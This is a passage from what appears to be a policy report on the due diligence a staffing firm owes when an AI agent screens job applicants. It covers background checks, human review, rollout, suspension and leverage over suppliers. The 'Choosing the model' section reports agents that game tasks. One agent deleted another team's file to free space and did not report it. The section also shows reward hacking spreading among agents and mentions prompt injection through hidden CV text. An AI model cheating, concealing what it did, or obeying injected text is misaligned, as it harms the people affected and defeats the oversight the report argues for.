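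The biggest gain may come from ordering background checks later. The firm estimated a 1% yearly chance that the checks of all 200,000 applicants would become public.

| When the firm orders a check | Checks a year | Expected number of people exposed a year |
|---|---|---|
| On every application | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| After the agent forwards an applicant | 56,400 | 564 |
| When a client wants to hire the applicant | 2,820 | About 28 |

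Checking for convictions only when a client wants to hire someone removes nearly 99% of the exposure, even if security stays the same. A false match also surfaces when a recruiter is already talking to the applicant and can ask about it. However, the client may wait several days, and an applicant with a real conviction may lose a job that seemed certain.

The firm can also limit how much of each background check the agent sees. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, runs payroll with an agent that receives only reference codes and the reasons for any flags, never salaries or bank details. The background-check tool could likewise return only "no relevant record", "confirmed record" or "uncertain match", and send the last two to a recruiter.

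Under tight limits, the agent will fail at tasks that a broader tool would have let it finish. Staff will ask for exceptions, and after a year these may add up to the access that the firm first refused. Tight limits also do not help when the harmful act is part of the agent's job. This agent's job was to reject applicants, so no restriction on its tools would have protected the 3,600 applicants.

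### What only the provider or only the deployer can do

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organisation that authorises an agent's action and bears the consequences should have the final say over it. A model developer knows its model best, but it doesn't know the local rules, contracts and approval chains that apply to a particular decision. Wang is also promoting his own control system, and his argument falls short in the recruitment case, where the applicant bears the worst consequences but has no say. But he is right about this division of knowledge, which also exists between the harness provider and the staffing firm.

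| | Only the harness provider can | Only the staffing firm can |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Build the settings and choose the defaults | Decide which actions its own recruiters must take |
| Records | Make the software log each step, including the text the model received | Record why it wrote each instruction and why a reviewer overruled the agent |
| Purpose | Refuse to support certain uses | Decide what the agent is for |
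| Reviewers | Design a clear approval screen that shows the original CV | Hire and train them, and give them time and authority |
| Context | Warn about failures it has seen at other clients | Know which town has one big employer and which clients need a certificate |

Defaults matter because many customers will never change them. By default, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts only for the session. A recruitment harness could similarly let an agent read without approval but require a person to approve every rejection, unless the customer deliberately changes that setting.

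If the harness has no setting for approving rejections, the staffing firm can't add one by writing instructions. IMDA advises buyers in that position to consider another product or reduce what the agent does. The firm could also press the provider for the feature, preferably before signing the contract. An approval screen only helps if the firm employs someone to read it.

### Choosing the model

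The choice of model affects how far the firm can trust an agent to do a task as intended. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking a shortcut that satisfies the check but defeats the purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

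| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. With so few runs, the estimates are rough, and the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. A three-point difference is too small to justify choosing one model over another, but the gap between 4% and 50% is large enough.

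The model's version matters as much as its maker. The figures for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the figure for Anthropic's Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions. A harness provider that moves its clients to another model from the same developer could multiply the risk without any client noticing. The staffing firm should know which version its agent uses and have a say before the provider changes it. If the firm knowingly keeps a model that cheats in half of Gray Swan's runs, and adds no other safeguard, it can hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable.

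Most of the firm's risks remain even if a model's score is low. An agent that faithfully applied the certificate rule would never have cheated, but it would still have rejected the same 3,600 people. Gray Swan separately tests for bias and for resistance to prompt injection, which means attacks through hidden instructions. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on the prompt injection test, so a firm worried about hidden text in CVs might rank the models differently.

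Cheating also seems to be a small part of what goes wrong in ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI classifier put 43.4% of them under overeagerness and 6.0% under reward hacking, the technical name for this kind of cheating. The imagined rent agent that emailed a tenant's manager was overeager in this sense. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the sources, such as GitHub, overrepresent programmers.

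Agents may also behave worse alongside other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If the firm's screening agent shares a record of past work with other agents, testing its model alone may understate how often it cheats.

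Cheating is hard to measure. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its figures on attempted cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers. That is a reason to want a second tester, but Gray Swan's comparison is still worth using because it is the only broad one available. The deploying firm can use the scores to rule models out, then test the remaining ones on its own old applications.

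### Which actions need a person's decision

IMDA advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes decisions and for irreversible actions, such as sending communications. A rejection email involves both. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers. Data protection law also gives the staffing firm reason to require human approval.

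The agent rejects 143,600 applicants a year. Reviewing each rejection for two minutes would take about 4,800 hours, or three full-time staff. If each employee costs the firm EUR 50,000 a year, a review costs about one euro, which a company with a turnover of EUR 1.8 billion can afford. Whether two minutes is long enough for a proper review is harder to judge.

At 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read 480 words in two minutes, about one page of a CV, which leaves no time for the letter, the job requirements or any thought. Two minutes is enough to notice that the agent has overlooked a licence printed near the top, but not to work out whether an unusual career fits the job. If the approval screen shows the same shortened CV that the model received, the reviewer couldn't find a certificate that was cut even in an hour.

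Reviewers' attention is also a problem. If 3,600 of the 143,600 rejections are wrong, a reviewer sees one wrong rejection in every 40, or about one every 80 minutes. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right, and an agent whose rejections are 97.5% right is very likely to cause it.

Evidence suggests that people often follow automated recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The study was online and no real jobs were at stake, but there is similar evidence from real workplaces. When Poland used a computer program to sort unemployed people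 into categories, job centre staff could overrule it but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Some of that will have been honest agreement. That is harder to say of doctors at the American health insurer Cigna, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through an automated system, as ProPublica reported in 2023. Cigna disputed the report.

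The firm could spend its 4,800 hours differently, for instance by reviewing a quarter of the rejections for eight minutes each. Suppose a reviewer catches 20% of wrong rejections in two minutes and 70% in eight. These figures are guesses, and the firm would have to replace them with its own rates.

| Review | Hours a year | Wrong rejections that reach a reviewer | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rejection, 2 minutes | 4,800 | 3,600 | 720 |
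| A random quarter, 8 minutes | 4,800 | 900 | 630 |
| A chosen quarter that contains half the errors, 8 minutes | 4,800 | 1,800 | 1,260 |
| Every rejection, 8 minutes | 19,100 | 3,600 | 2,520 |

Reviewing fewer people for longer works better only if the firm can guess where the errors are, and before it investigated, it had no reason to look at older applicants in particular. Reviewing only a quarter of people also leaves more than 100,000 whom the agent alone has rejected, which the GDPR may not allow. Spending eight minutes on each person would take about 12 staff and still miss 1,080 of the 3,600 wrong rejections, while changing the two settings prevents all of them.

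Human review is a poor substitute for fixing the agent, but it catches some errors that nobody anticipated. To improve it, reviewers should read the original application and form a view before seeing the agent's proposal. IMDA suggests asking for a written reason on high-risk decisions, which would discourage automatic approval. One extra minute for each rejection would take about 2,400 hours, or another one and a half staff. Reviewers also need permission to be slow, because training about automation bias will change little if managers count cases per hour.

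To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent. A very short response time is a clear sign. The override rate is harder to interpret, since even a perfect reviewer in this case would overrule the agent only 2.5% of the time. The firm could learn more by adding test cases, which are applications that experienced recruiters have already judged suitable but that are marked as rejections. If one case in every 100 were a test, this would add about 48 hours of work a year, and the firm could replace the guesses in the table with the share of test cases that reviewers caught. Nobody should send an email based on a test case.

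### Starting in stages

IMDA and the OECD both recommend a gradual rollout. The staffing firm can begin with a trial in which the agent proposes decisions that nobody acts on, while recruiters decide the same applications without seeing its proposals. Recruiters would need 200 hours to review 4,000 applications at three minutes each. About 800 of the applicants would belong to the older group. The agent would forward about 168 of them instead of the 240 expected at the other applicants' rate, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

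With only 200 applications, the same comparison would be eight people against 12, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. Even the larger trial would probably miss a rare harm. If a false criminal match affects one applicant in 10,000, a trial of 4,000 has only a one-in-three chance of including a case. After the trial, the firm could let the agent work for one client or one kind of job, with a person approving each rejection, and extend its use as results come in. Each stage delays the savings, so managers will be tempted to move on when a stage's end date arrives, whatever the results. It would be better for the firm to write down beforehand what result would stop the rollout.

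### What stops the agent, and what restarts it

The OECD recommends preparing a response plan before deployment. The plan should define the situations that call for correction, the signs that reveal them, who is on the response team, who may make which decisions, and how much of the response is automated. For the recruitment agent, the triggers might be a gap between groups that exceeds a set size, a single confirmed false conviction, or a jump in rejections after a model update. Someone must be able to stop the agent without first persuading the manager whose targets depend on it.

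The harness provider has to build the switch, which should let the firm stop some of the agent's actions while others continue. The firm may need to stop background checks but keep screening, or hold all rejections while the agent goes on forwarding applicants. IMDA also recommends blocking actions by default when the approval system fails or no reviewer is reachable, so that rejections wait instead of going out unreviewed.

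The OECD expects companies that develop or operate AI systems to responsibly cease deployment when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is occurring, until they can manage the risks sufficiently. The firm receives about 800 applications each working day, so a two-week suspension leaves 8,000 people waiting. Screening those applications by hand at three minutes each takes 400 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for five people. If the firm hasn't kept five recruiters who can still screen applications, it will look for reasons to keep the system running. Applicants also miss out on jobs while they wait, which is a reason to suspend only the harmful part of the system if the firm can separate it.

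The OECD calls for "a high bar" before anyone redeploys a model that is demonstrably capable of causing harm. It wants extensive testing and validation, ideally with outside stakeholders. If no sufficiently robust fix exists, the company should look for an alternative, such as retiring the model. The OECD sets no numerical threshold. In the recruitment case, a reasonable bar would be to have the corrected agent reassess the 40,000 older applicants, compare their results with everyone else's, check that the correction hasn't harmed another group, and show the results to a union or applicants' organisation before the restart.

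The firm should also clear the agent's notes and any record it shares with other agents. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. A restarted agent that can still read its old notes may repeat the fault, so the firm should keep those notes as evidence somewhere the agent can't reach.

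### What affected people are told

Applicants need to know before they apply that an agent will screen them, and how to ask for a person instead. After the decision, they need to know the reason for it. The OECD suggests giving the main factors in clear and simple terms, or explaining why similar-looking cases had different outcomes, so that people can challenge the decision. It accepts that explanations can add cost and sometimes make a system less accurate. Some applicants will use the reasons to tailor their next CV, which does little harm if the reasons are real requirements of the job.

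A notice such as "we use AI to help process applications" is too general to act on. IMDA cautions that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did, so the firm shouldn't send that reasoning to an applicant as an explanation. The firm can instead state facts it can check, such as the requirement the applicant didn't meet and the information the agent had.

These measures do not protect a stranger whose conviction appears by mistake in an applicant's background check. The recruiter should therefore ask the applicant about any uncertain match before it counts against anyone, and report false matches to the background-check company.

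A specific reason for rejection would have helped expose the certificate rule. If the email had read, "We found no vocational certificate in the last ten years of your CV," anyone who had earned one 15 years ago could have written back the same day. The firm would then have heard about the provider's default from its applicants long before it thought to rerun 40,000 applications.

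## Using leverage over suppliers and customers

The harness provider controls the default that cut applicants' CVs to the last ten years, so the staffing firm can only press the provider to change it. Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles and its commentary explain how a company should use its leverage in cases like this.

### Use it, build it, or consider leaving

Under the United Nations commentary, a company with leverage should use it. A company without leverage may be able to gain some by offering training or other incentives, or by working with others. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing credible assessments of how leaving would harm people's rights. The CSDDD goes only as far as suspending the relationship.

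Deciding whether to stay is harder when a relationship is "crucial", meaning that it supplies something essential for which no reasonable alternative source exists. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides. A company that stays must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and must accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences.

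Companies tend to estimate their leverage from their share of the other side's revenue. Shift's *Using Leverage in Business Relationships to Reduce Human Rights Risks* cautions that even a dominant company faces many questions about how to use its position well. Leverage also depends on whether a company could end the relationship. A staffing firm that couldn't process applications without its agent has little leverage over the harness provider, however much it pays, because both sides know it won't leave.

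The OECD lists many ways to apply pressure, and most of them look different depending on who is pressing whom.

| Means | Staffing firm on harness provider | Staffing firm on model developer | Harness provider on its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Negotiates logs, approval steps and notice of changes | Mostly accepts standard terms | Writes the terms |
| Purchasing conditions | Price, deadlines, length of contract | Choice of a rival's model | Discounts for keeping approval steps on |
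| Usage policies | Asks for stricter rules on recruitment | Asks what the policy means for recruitment | Forbids particular uses |
| Access limits | Stops using one function | Stops sending applicants' data | Removes a feature, caps volume, closes an account |
| Joint action | With the provider's other clients | Through the provider, trade associations or unions | With other harness providers |
| Appeals to regulators | Reports a dangerous system | Reports a faulty model | Reports a customer's unlawful use |

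### Pressing a provider that needs the business

The staffing firm brings in 12% of the harness provider's revenue, so the provider will listen. The firm should begin by asking why the ten-year limit exists. The provider introduced it to save money, because developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. If a full CV adds 1,000 tokens and the agent reads it five times per application, then at EUR 5 per million tokens, using full CVs would cost an extra EUR 5,000 a year for the firm's 200,000 applications and EUR 42,500 for all 1.7 million that pass through the provider's software. The firm could offer to pay its EUR 5,000 share.

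The firm should also look at its own purchasing. If its buyers forced down the price per application, they gave the provider a reason to send the model less text, and so helped to create the default setting the firm is complaining about.

The OECD suggests a corrective action plan with clear deadlines and indicators. Here, the provider could switch off the limit for the firm within a week, and the firm could rerun the 40,000 older applicants' files to check the result. The provider could then change the default for every client within two months. If it delays, the firm can go from the account manager to the provider's senior management or board, make a longer contract depend on the change, or say privately that it won't renew. These steps work best shortly before the firm signs or renews a contract.

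The provider can fairly object to changing the default for everyone, because its other clients never asked for the change and it would alter which of their applicants get through, much as a developer's silent model update would. It should therefore tell those clients about the change, show them the staffing firm's results and give them a few weeks to test the new setting. It should still switch clients that never reply.

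The staffing firm isn't strictly involved in wrongful rejections at the provider's other clients, since its operations have no connection with them, but it still has good reason to press for the wider change. It found the fault, and asking for a general fix takes almost no extra effort. Leaving would protect the firm's own applicants, but the other 1.5 million applications a year would still go through the same default. The provider would also lose the one client that had objected. Leaving makes sense if the provider refuses to fix the firm's own version, or if similar faults keep appearing.

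### Why codes and one-sided contracts disappoint

Clothing and food companies have pressed suppliers for decades, often through codes of conduct, which are lists of labour standards that a supplier agrees to meet. *The ETI Code of Labour Practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) used case studies in five countries to assess one of the better-known codes, that of Britain's Ethical Trading Initiative. The study found improvements in easily visible matters, such as health and safety, and much less change in freedom of association and discrimination. Permanent workers gained more than casual and migrant workers.

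A code of conduct for AI suppliers would probably have the same result. The harness provider would publish an ethics policy and put a notice on the application form, but the discrimination against older applicants would continue, and nobody could see it without comparing thousands of decisions.

Buyers also undermine their own codes of conduct when they pay suppliers too little. In an International Labour Organization survey of 1,454 suppliers in 87 countries, published in 2017, 39% reported accepting orders priced below their production costs. A factory that loses money on an order will struggle to pay for shorter hours or safer machines, even if it has signed a code that requires them.

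Many buyers respond with tougher contracts that put every duty on the supplier. Suppose the harness provider guarantees that the agent will never discriminate. The provider signs because it needs the business, but it can't keep the promise, because the staffing firm's own rule was one cause of the discrimination. If the provider's engineers later notice in the logs that older applicants do badly, they have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would mean admitting a breach. The guarantee also gives the firm less reason to look. Once the problem comes out, the guarantee lets the firm claim money from the provider but gives the applicants nothing.

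In 2021 a working group of the American Bar Association published model clauses for supply contracts that replace such guarantees with due diligence by both sides. The buyer commits to responsible purchasing, and the parties try to repair a harm before using the usual remedies for breach. The example below shows how the two approaches might differ for an agent.

| Subject | One-sided clause | Shared clause |
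|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | The provider guarantees there will be none | The provider reports faults within five days, and a report alone is no breach |
| Price and time | The firm may cut the price or bring the launch forward | The price covers whole CVs and testing, and an earlier launch needs the same tests |
| Model changes | The provider bears all consequences | The provider passes on notice at once, and the firm tests the new version first |
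| Logs | The provider keeps whatever the firm may need | Each side keeps named records for a set time |
| Harm to applicants | The provider reimburses the firm | Each side pays towards repairing its own part |
| Ending the contract | The firm may leave at once after any breach | The provider gets time to correct, and the firm may suspend a single function |

If the buyer signs the shared version of the clause and then doesn't test, a court or a rejected applicant could use its promise to test as evidence against it. Some lawyers will advise against signing for that reason, which suggests that the clause would change what the buyer does.

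### How clothing brands pooled their leverage in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza clothing factory building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Its factories had supplied brands that already had codes of conduct. The next month, brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers.

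A single brand often bought only part of a factory's output, so the owner could ignore it and sell to others. Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected every factory, and if an owner refused to make repairs, all the signatories had to stop buying there. Around 100 factories lost their Accord customers in the first five years. By 2018, factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though most still had some repairs outstanding.

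The Accord was also binding on the brands. They paid for the inspections in proportion to the volume they bought, and agreed to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable for the factories. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, whereas under a voluntary code the buyer judges whether it has kept its own promises. The unions brought two cases, and both ended in settlements, one for USD 2.3 million.

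The Accord left out wages and most other labour rights. Anner (2018) calculated in *Binding Power* that the prices buyers paid to Bangladeshi factories fell by 13% after Rana Plaza, so brands that demanded safer buildings were paying less for the clothes made in them. In 2020 a body that includes factory owners took over the work in Bangladesh. The brands and unions signed a successor agreement in 2021 and later extended the model to Pakistan.

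The harness provider's clients could copy parts of this. Three clients of the staffing firm's size would account for over a third of the provider's revenue. They could agree with a trade union on one discrimination test, pay an independent tester in proportion to the number of applications each receives, and give the union the right to enforce the agreement against them. Clients would be most tempted to drop the union's role, but without it the agreement would be another code of conduct. Discrimination is also harder to identify than a cracked column, which any engineer can see. Companies can argue for months about whether a gap in forwarding rates is discrimination, so the agreement would have to state beforehand what gap counts.

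Competition law limits such cooperation, and the OECD repeats this warning for nearly every use of leverage it suggests. Competitors generally may not fix prices, divide up customers or jointly boycott a supplier for commercial ends. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow for agreements that only ensure compliance with sufficiently precise rules in binding treaties. So the clients could probably share a test, but they should take legal advice before agreeing to leave a supplier together, and they shouldn't discuss what each pays.

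### A developer that would hardly notice

The staffing firm provides 12% of the harness provider's revenue but less than 0.01% of the model developer's. More than 1,200 such firms would have to act together to reach a 12% share of the model developer's revenue. All of the harness provider's clients combined would provide less than 0.1% of it, assuming they use the model in much the same way.

Developers also need evidence of where their models fail. The staffing firm can rerun 40,000 real applications and show exactly where a model version goes wrong. The developer can't do this because it lacks both the applications and their outcomes. A well-documented fault has a better chance of reaching an engineer than a general complaint from a small customer. The firm should report the fault through the harness provider, which has a right under the AI Act to the information it needs. The firm can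 also go to the regulator.

Scattered customers can sometimes get a developer to change a decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. Those users wanted a product they liked, and OpenAI could restore it at little expense. Applicants who have been harmed have less influence because they aren't the developer's customers.

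Investors can influence developers that customers can't, because companies that keep raising money depend on their investors. According to the OECD, AI accounted for 56% of venture capital by the third quarter of 2025. Investors can question management, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors or sell their shares. From 2022, one investor coalition approached 44 technology companies that had no public AI principles, and 14 more companies had announced principles by 2023, though publishing them is easier than applying them. In November 2025, Project Liberty Institute (2025) and the UN's B-Tech Project announced a year of consultations to produce more practical guidance for technology investors.

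### Are model developers "control points"?

Because no company can examine everyone in its value chain, the OECD suggests concentrating on control points. These are key points of visibility, leverage or transformation, where relatively few companies deal with many others and where regulation and audits already apply or soon will. The idea is familiar from minerals, where a few smelters process ore from many mines. The OECD thinks some large AI companies may be control points, including those behind foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. If such a company does its due diligence well, its customers can rely on that to some extent and needn't examine every company behind it.

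Asking the developer works fairly well for harm that happens before a model reaches its customers. The developer chooses the training data and the firms that label it, so it is the right company to ask how the labelers are treated, and one thorough answer could serve thousands of deployers.

Leverage over the model developer works badly for harm that arises after the model is built. The 3,600 older applicants went missing because of an instruction and a harness setting, so the developer could have done perfect due diligence without finding any of those cases. For discrimination in screening, the 300-person harness provider is a better target for leverage, since all 1.7 million applications pass through its defaults. The background-check company may also be a good target. If only a few companies in a country sell criminal record checks, a better rule at one of them for matching records to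 people would protect applicants at a great many employers.

Under the OECD's definition, a company can be a point of visibility without being a point of leverage, as the largest AI developers are for a staffing firm. The OECD acknowledges that there are only a handful of general-purpose AI developers and that leaving one may be difficult or impossible. Where a company can't leave, the OECD recommends reporting the situation internally, continuing to monitor the supplier and revisiting the decision when circumstances change. It also says a company may benefit from publicly explaining why it stayed and what it is doing about the harm.

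For the staffing firm, this concession is too generous. Several developers sell models that can read a CV, and others publish models that a company can run on its own servers. The firm may have to give up its agent if it stops using general-purpose AI, but it can leave any one developer, so the relationship isn't "crucial" in the UN's sense. The obstacle is more likely to be a harness that supports only one developer's models. Before it signs, the firm should ask for a harness that supports models from at least two developers, and it should keep testing the second developer's model. It can run these tests on the 4,000 applications that its recruiters judged before the agent went live, so each new test needs hardly any extra recruiter time.

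If every developer buys labelled data from contractors that treat their workers badly, switching won't help, because the firm is linked to that harm whichever model it picks. It can then only join others in putting pressure on developers, or turn to investors and regulators. In that case, the OECD's advice to explain publicly why it stays with its supplier becomes useful.

### When the developer changes or withdraws a model

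Leverage also runs the other way. A model developer can change a deployer's agent, or stop it working, without asking anybody.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. In June 2025, amid reports that its competitor OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf complained that it had received less than five days' notice. A harness provider needs the same preparations for both kinds of event, even though OpenAI's withdrawal protected users and Anthropic's was a commercial decision.

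Developers also routinely retire model versions, usually with weeks or months of notice. Suppose the staffing firm's developer gives 60 days, and the harness provider takes 40 of them to tell its clients. The firm then has 20 days to test the replacement, examine any gap between groups and discuss it with a union. The contract should require the provider to pass on notice within a few working days and to keep the old version running until the last possible date. If the replacement fails the test, the firm needs its second model, or five recruiters who can take over 800 applications a day.

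Wang wants the deployer to decide on individual actions, but accepts that the developer should be able to hold back a model with dangerous capabilities, because it will usually see the danger first. He describes the risk of giving the developer too much control as "authority without consequence", since the developer won't bear the results in each workplace. This division seems right, but it doesn't account for people who depend on an agent that is withdrawn.

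Withdrawing a model cuts off thousands of deployers at once, so the developer should weigh the harm of leaving, as the staffing firm would. The harm is mostly delay if an agent screens CVs, but it could be much worse if the agent answers a medical helpline at night. A developer can't assess every customer, but it can ask those that run essential services to register, and give them longer notice unless the model poses an immediate danger.

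### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli military, a step that a harness provider may one day have to take against a customer. Microsoft's published account shows how a supplier can investigate a customer without opening the customer's data.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Amnesty International (2025), the system handled millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it.

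Workers, former employees and activists also set up a protest encampment at Microsoft's headquarters that August (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026), and about a dozen employees were dismissed or arrested over protests (The New Arab, *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*). It is hard to say how much the protests contributed to the decision, but the review that led to it began nine days after the article and examined the article's allegations.

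Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the company had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services because its standard terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had refused to look at the customer's stored content, so investigators used the company's own business records, such as financial statements and emails. They found evidence for parts of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get.

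So the contract gave Microsoft the right to act, but Microsoft hadn't found a reason to through its own monitoring. Respect for customers' privacy only partly explains this, because Microsoft's own records confirmed the story in September, and most of those records presumably existed in May. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) argues that the company already had ample reason for heightened due diligence.

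The withdrawal probably didn't stop the surveillance. According to reporting reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft acted. The reporting also said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's request for comment. One supplier's exit has limited effect when a rival sells the same service. The Bangladesh Accord solved this problem by making every buyer leave together. EFF, the American digital rights group, urged Google and Amazon to do at least as much as Microsoft.

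Microsoft had to stop its own part whether or not the surveillance continued elsewhere. Amnesty International welcomed its decision to stop as a signal to other companies.

Critics thought the step was too narrow. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still sells the Israeli defence ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. Human Rights Watch called for a comprehensive review of Microsoft's business with the Israeli authorities, and Amnesty International called for an investigation of all its relevant contracts in Israel. In May 2026, five organisations complained in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* that Microsoft still hadn't published the law firm's findings, although the firm had finished its work.

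In the summary it released in June 2026, Microsoft promised stricter review before national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, periodic reviews of its policies, more guidance for staff and a channel for anonymous concerns. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* objects that nobody examined the military data and that the summary doesn't mention staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli branch. The measures address a weakness, because the best time to question a military intelligence customer is before it has moved its data in. But none of them commits Microsoft to publishing what it finds next time.

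Leaving may also have done some harm. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that the restrictions were complicating an American prosecution over the attacks of 7 October 2023, because the defendant was challenging how prosecutors could authenticate six recordings. The report is unconfirmed. If it is right, before disabling storage, a supplier should check whether courts or victims need anything in it and, if so, arrange for someone independent to preserve it.

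### When a harness provider restricts its own customers

Suppose a recruitment agency that brings in 3% of the harness provider's revenue has told its agent to reject anyone who mentions having children, and a rejected applicant complains to the provider. The provider can't judge the complaint without seeing the agency's instructions, so its terms should let it read instructions and settings, but not CVs, after a credible complaint. That would reveal the rule and be less intrusive than reading everything. If the terms don't allow it, the provider would have to search its billing records for clues, as Microsoft did.

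The provider should then impose the lightest restriction that will stop the harm. The OECD's options include refusing certain users, limiting how often a system can act, removing features and forbidding particular uses. The provider could first require the agency to delete the instruction. If the agency refused, the provider could stop the agent from sending rejections, so that a recruiter would have to send each one. Closing the account immediately would leave the agency's other applicants waiting for an answer.

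The steps a provider can take depend on who runs the software. A provider that hosts the software can remove a feature in minutes. If the agency has installed it on its own servers, the provider can only withhold support and updates, as the OECD suggests for products already sold. The agent would then keep rejecting parents and also miss security fixes. A provider of hiring software therefore has a human rights reason to host it, or at least to build in a licence check that can switch off automatic rejections.

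A provider of general-purpose harnesses has far more customers and knows less about each. For example, a provider might have 50,000 customers, five of whom are harassers. If an automated check catches four of the five but flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 500 innocent customers. The provider should therefore respond to a flag by suspending one dangerous feature, such as opening new accounts, until a person has reviewed the case.

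The staffing firm would be the hardest customer for the provider to press, because if the firm refused to drop its certificate rule, pressing it would put 12% of the provider's revenue at risk. This would be easier if the provider had written rules in advance and applied them to every customer, because it could point to a policy instead of accusing its best client. A restricted customer can still take its instructions to another provider, as Unit 8200 reportedly took its recordings to another cloud. A regulator's order would bind the customer wherever it went, so if a customer leaves with a discriminatory rule intact, the provider should report the rule to a regulator.

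## Checking and reporting whether the measures work

The staffing firm has dropped its certificate rule, and the harness provider now passes whole CVs to the model. When the firm reran old applications, it found that the gap had closed, but a new model version or a new instruction could reopen it. Principles 20 and 21 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover checking whether such measures work and reporting the results.

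Under *Guiding Principle 20*, a company should use descriptions as well as numbers to track whether its measures work, along with feedback from inside and outside the company. Under Principle 21, it must give enough information for an outsider to judge whether its response to a particular harm was adequate, so a statement that it "takes fairness seriously" would not be sufficient.

### Activity and results

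A company can track its own activity, such as assessments completed, or results for people, such as how many older applicants pass screening. Companies tend to track mostly activity because it is easier to count and they control it. A 2015 United Nations report on measuring how the Guiding Principles are working lists "Measuring commitments versus impacts" among the gaps in existing initiatives.

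| Measure | Activity | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Whole CVs passed to the model | Date the provider changed the setting | Forwarding rates of older and other applicants |
| Recruiters review rejections | Number of recruiters trained | Share of planted errors they catch |
| Background checks only before hiring | Policy approved | False matches per 10,000 checks, and days taken to correct them |
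| Applicants' panel | Meetings held | Proposals the firm adopted, and harms the panel reported first |

Activity figures still help explain a bad result. If reviewers catch few planted errors, the firm will want to know whether they received training. But a firm could complete every activity in the middle column while the agent kept rejecting the same people.

Results can mislead too, because the firm could close the forwarding gap by sending employers more older applicants for jobs they have no chance of getting. It should therefore also compare hiring rates for the older and younger applicants it forwards. Only one in 20 forwarded applicants is hired, so it takes most of a year to see enough hires for this comparison, while the firm can check forwarding rates every week.

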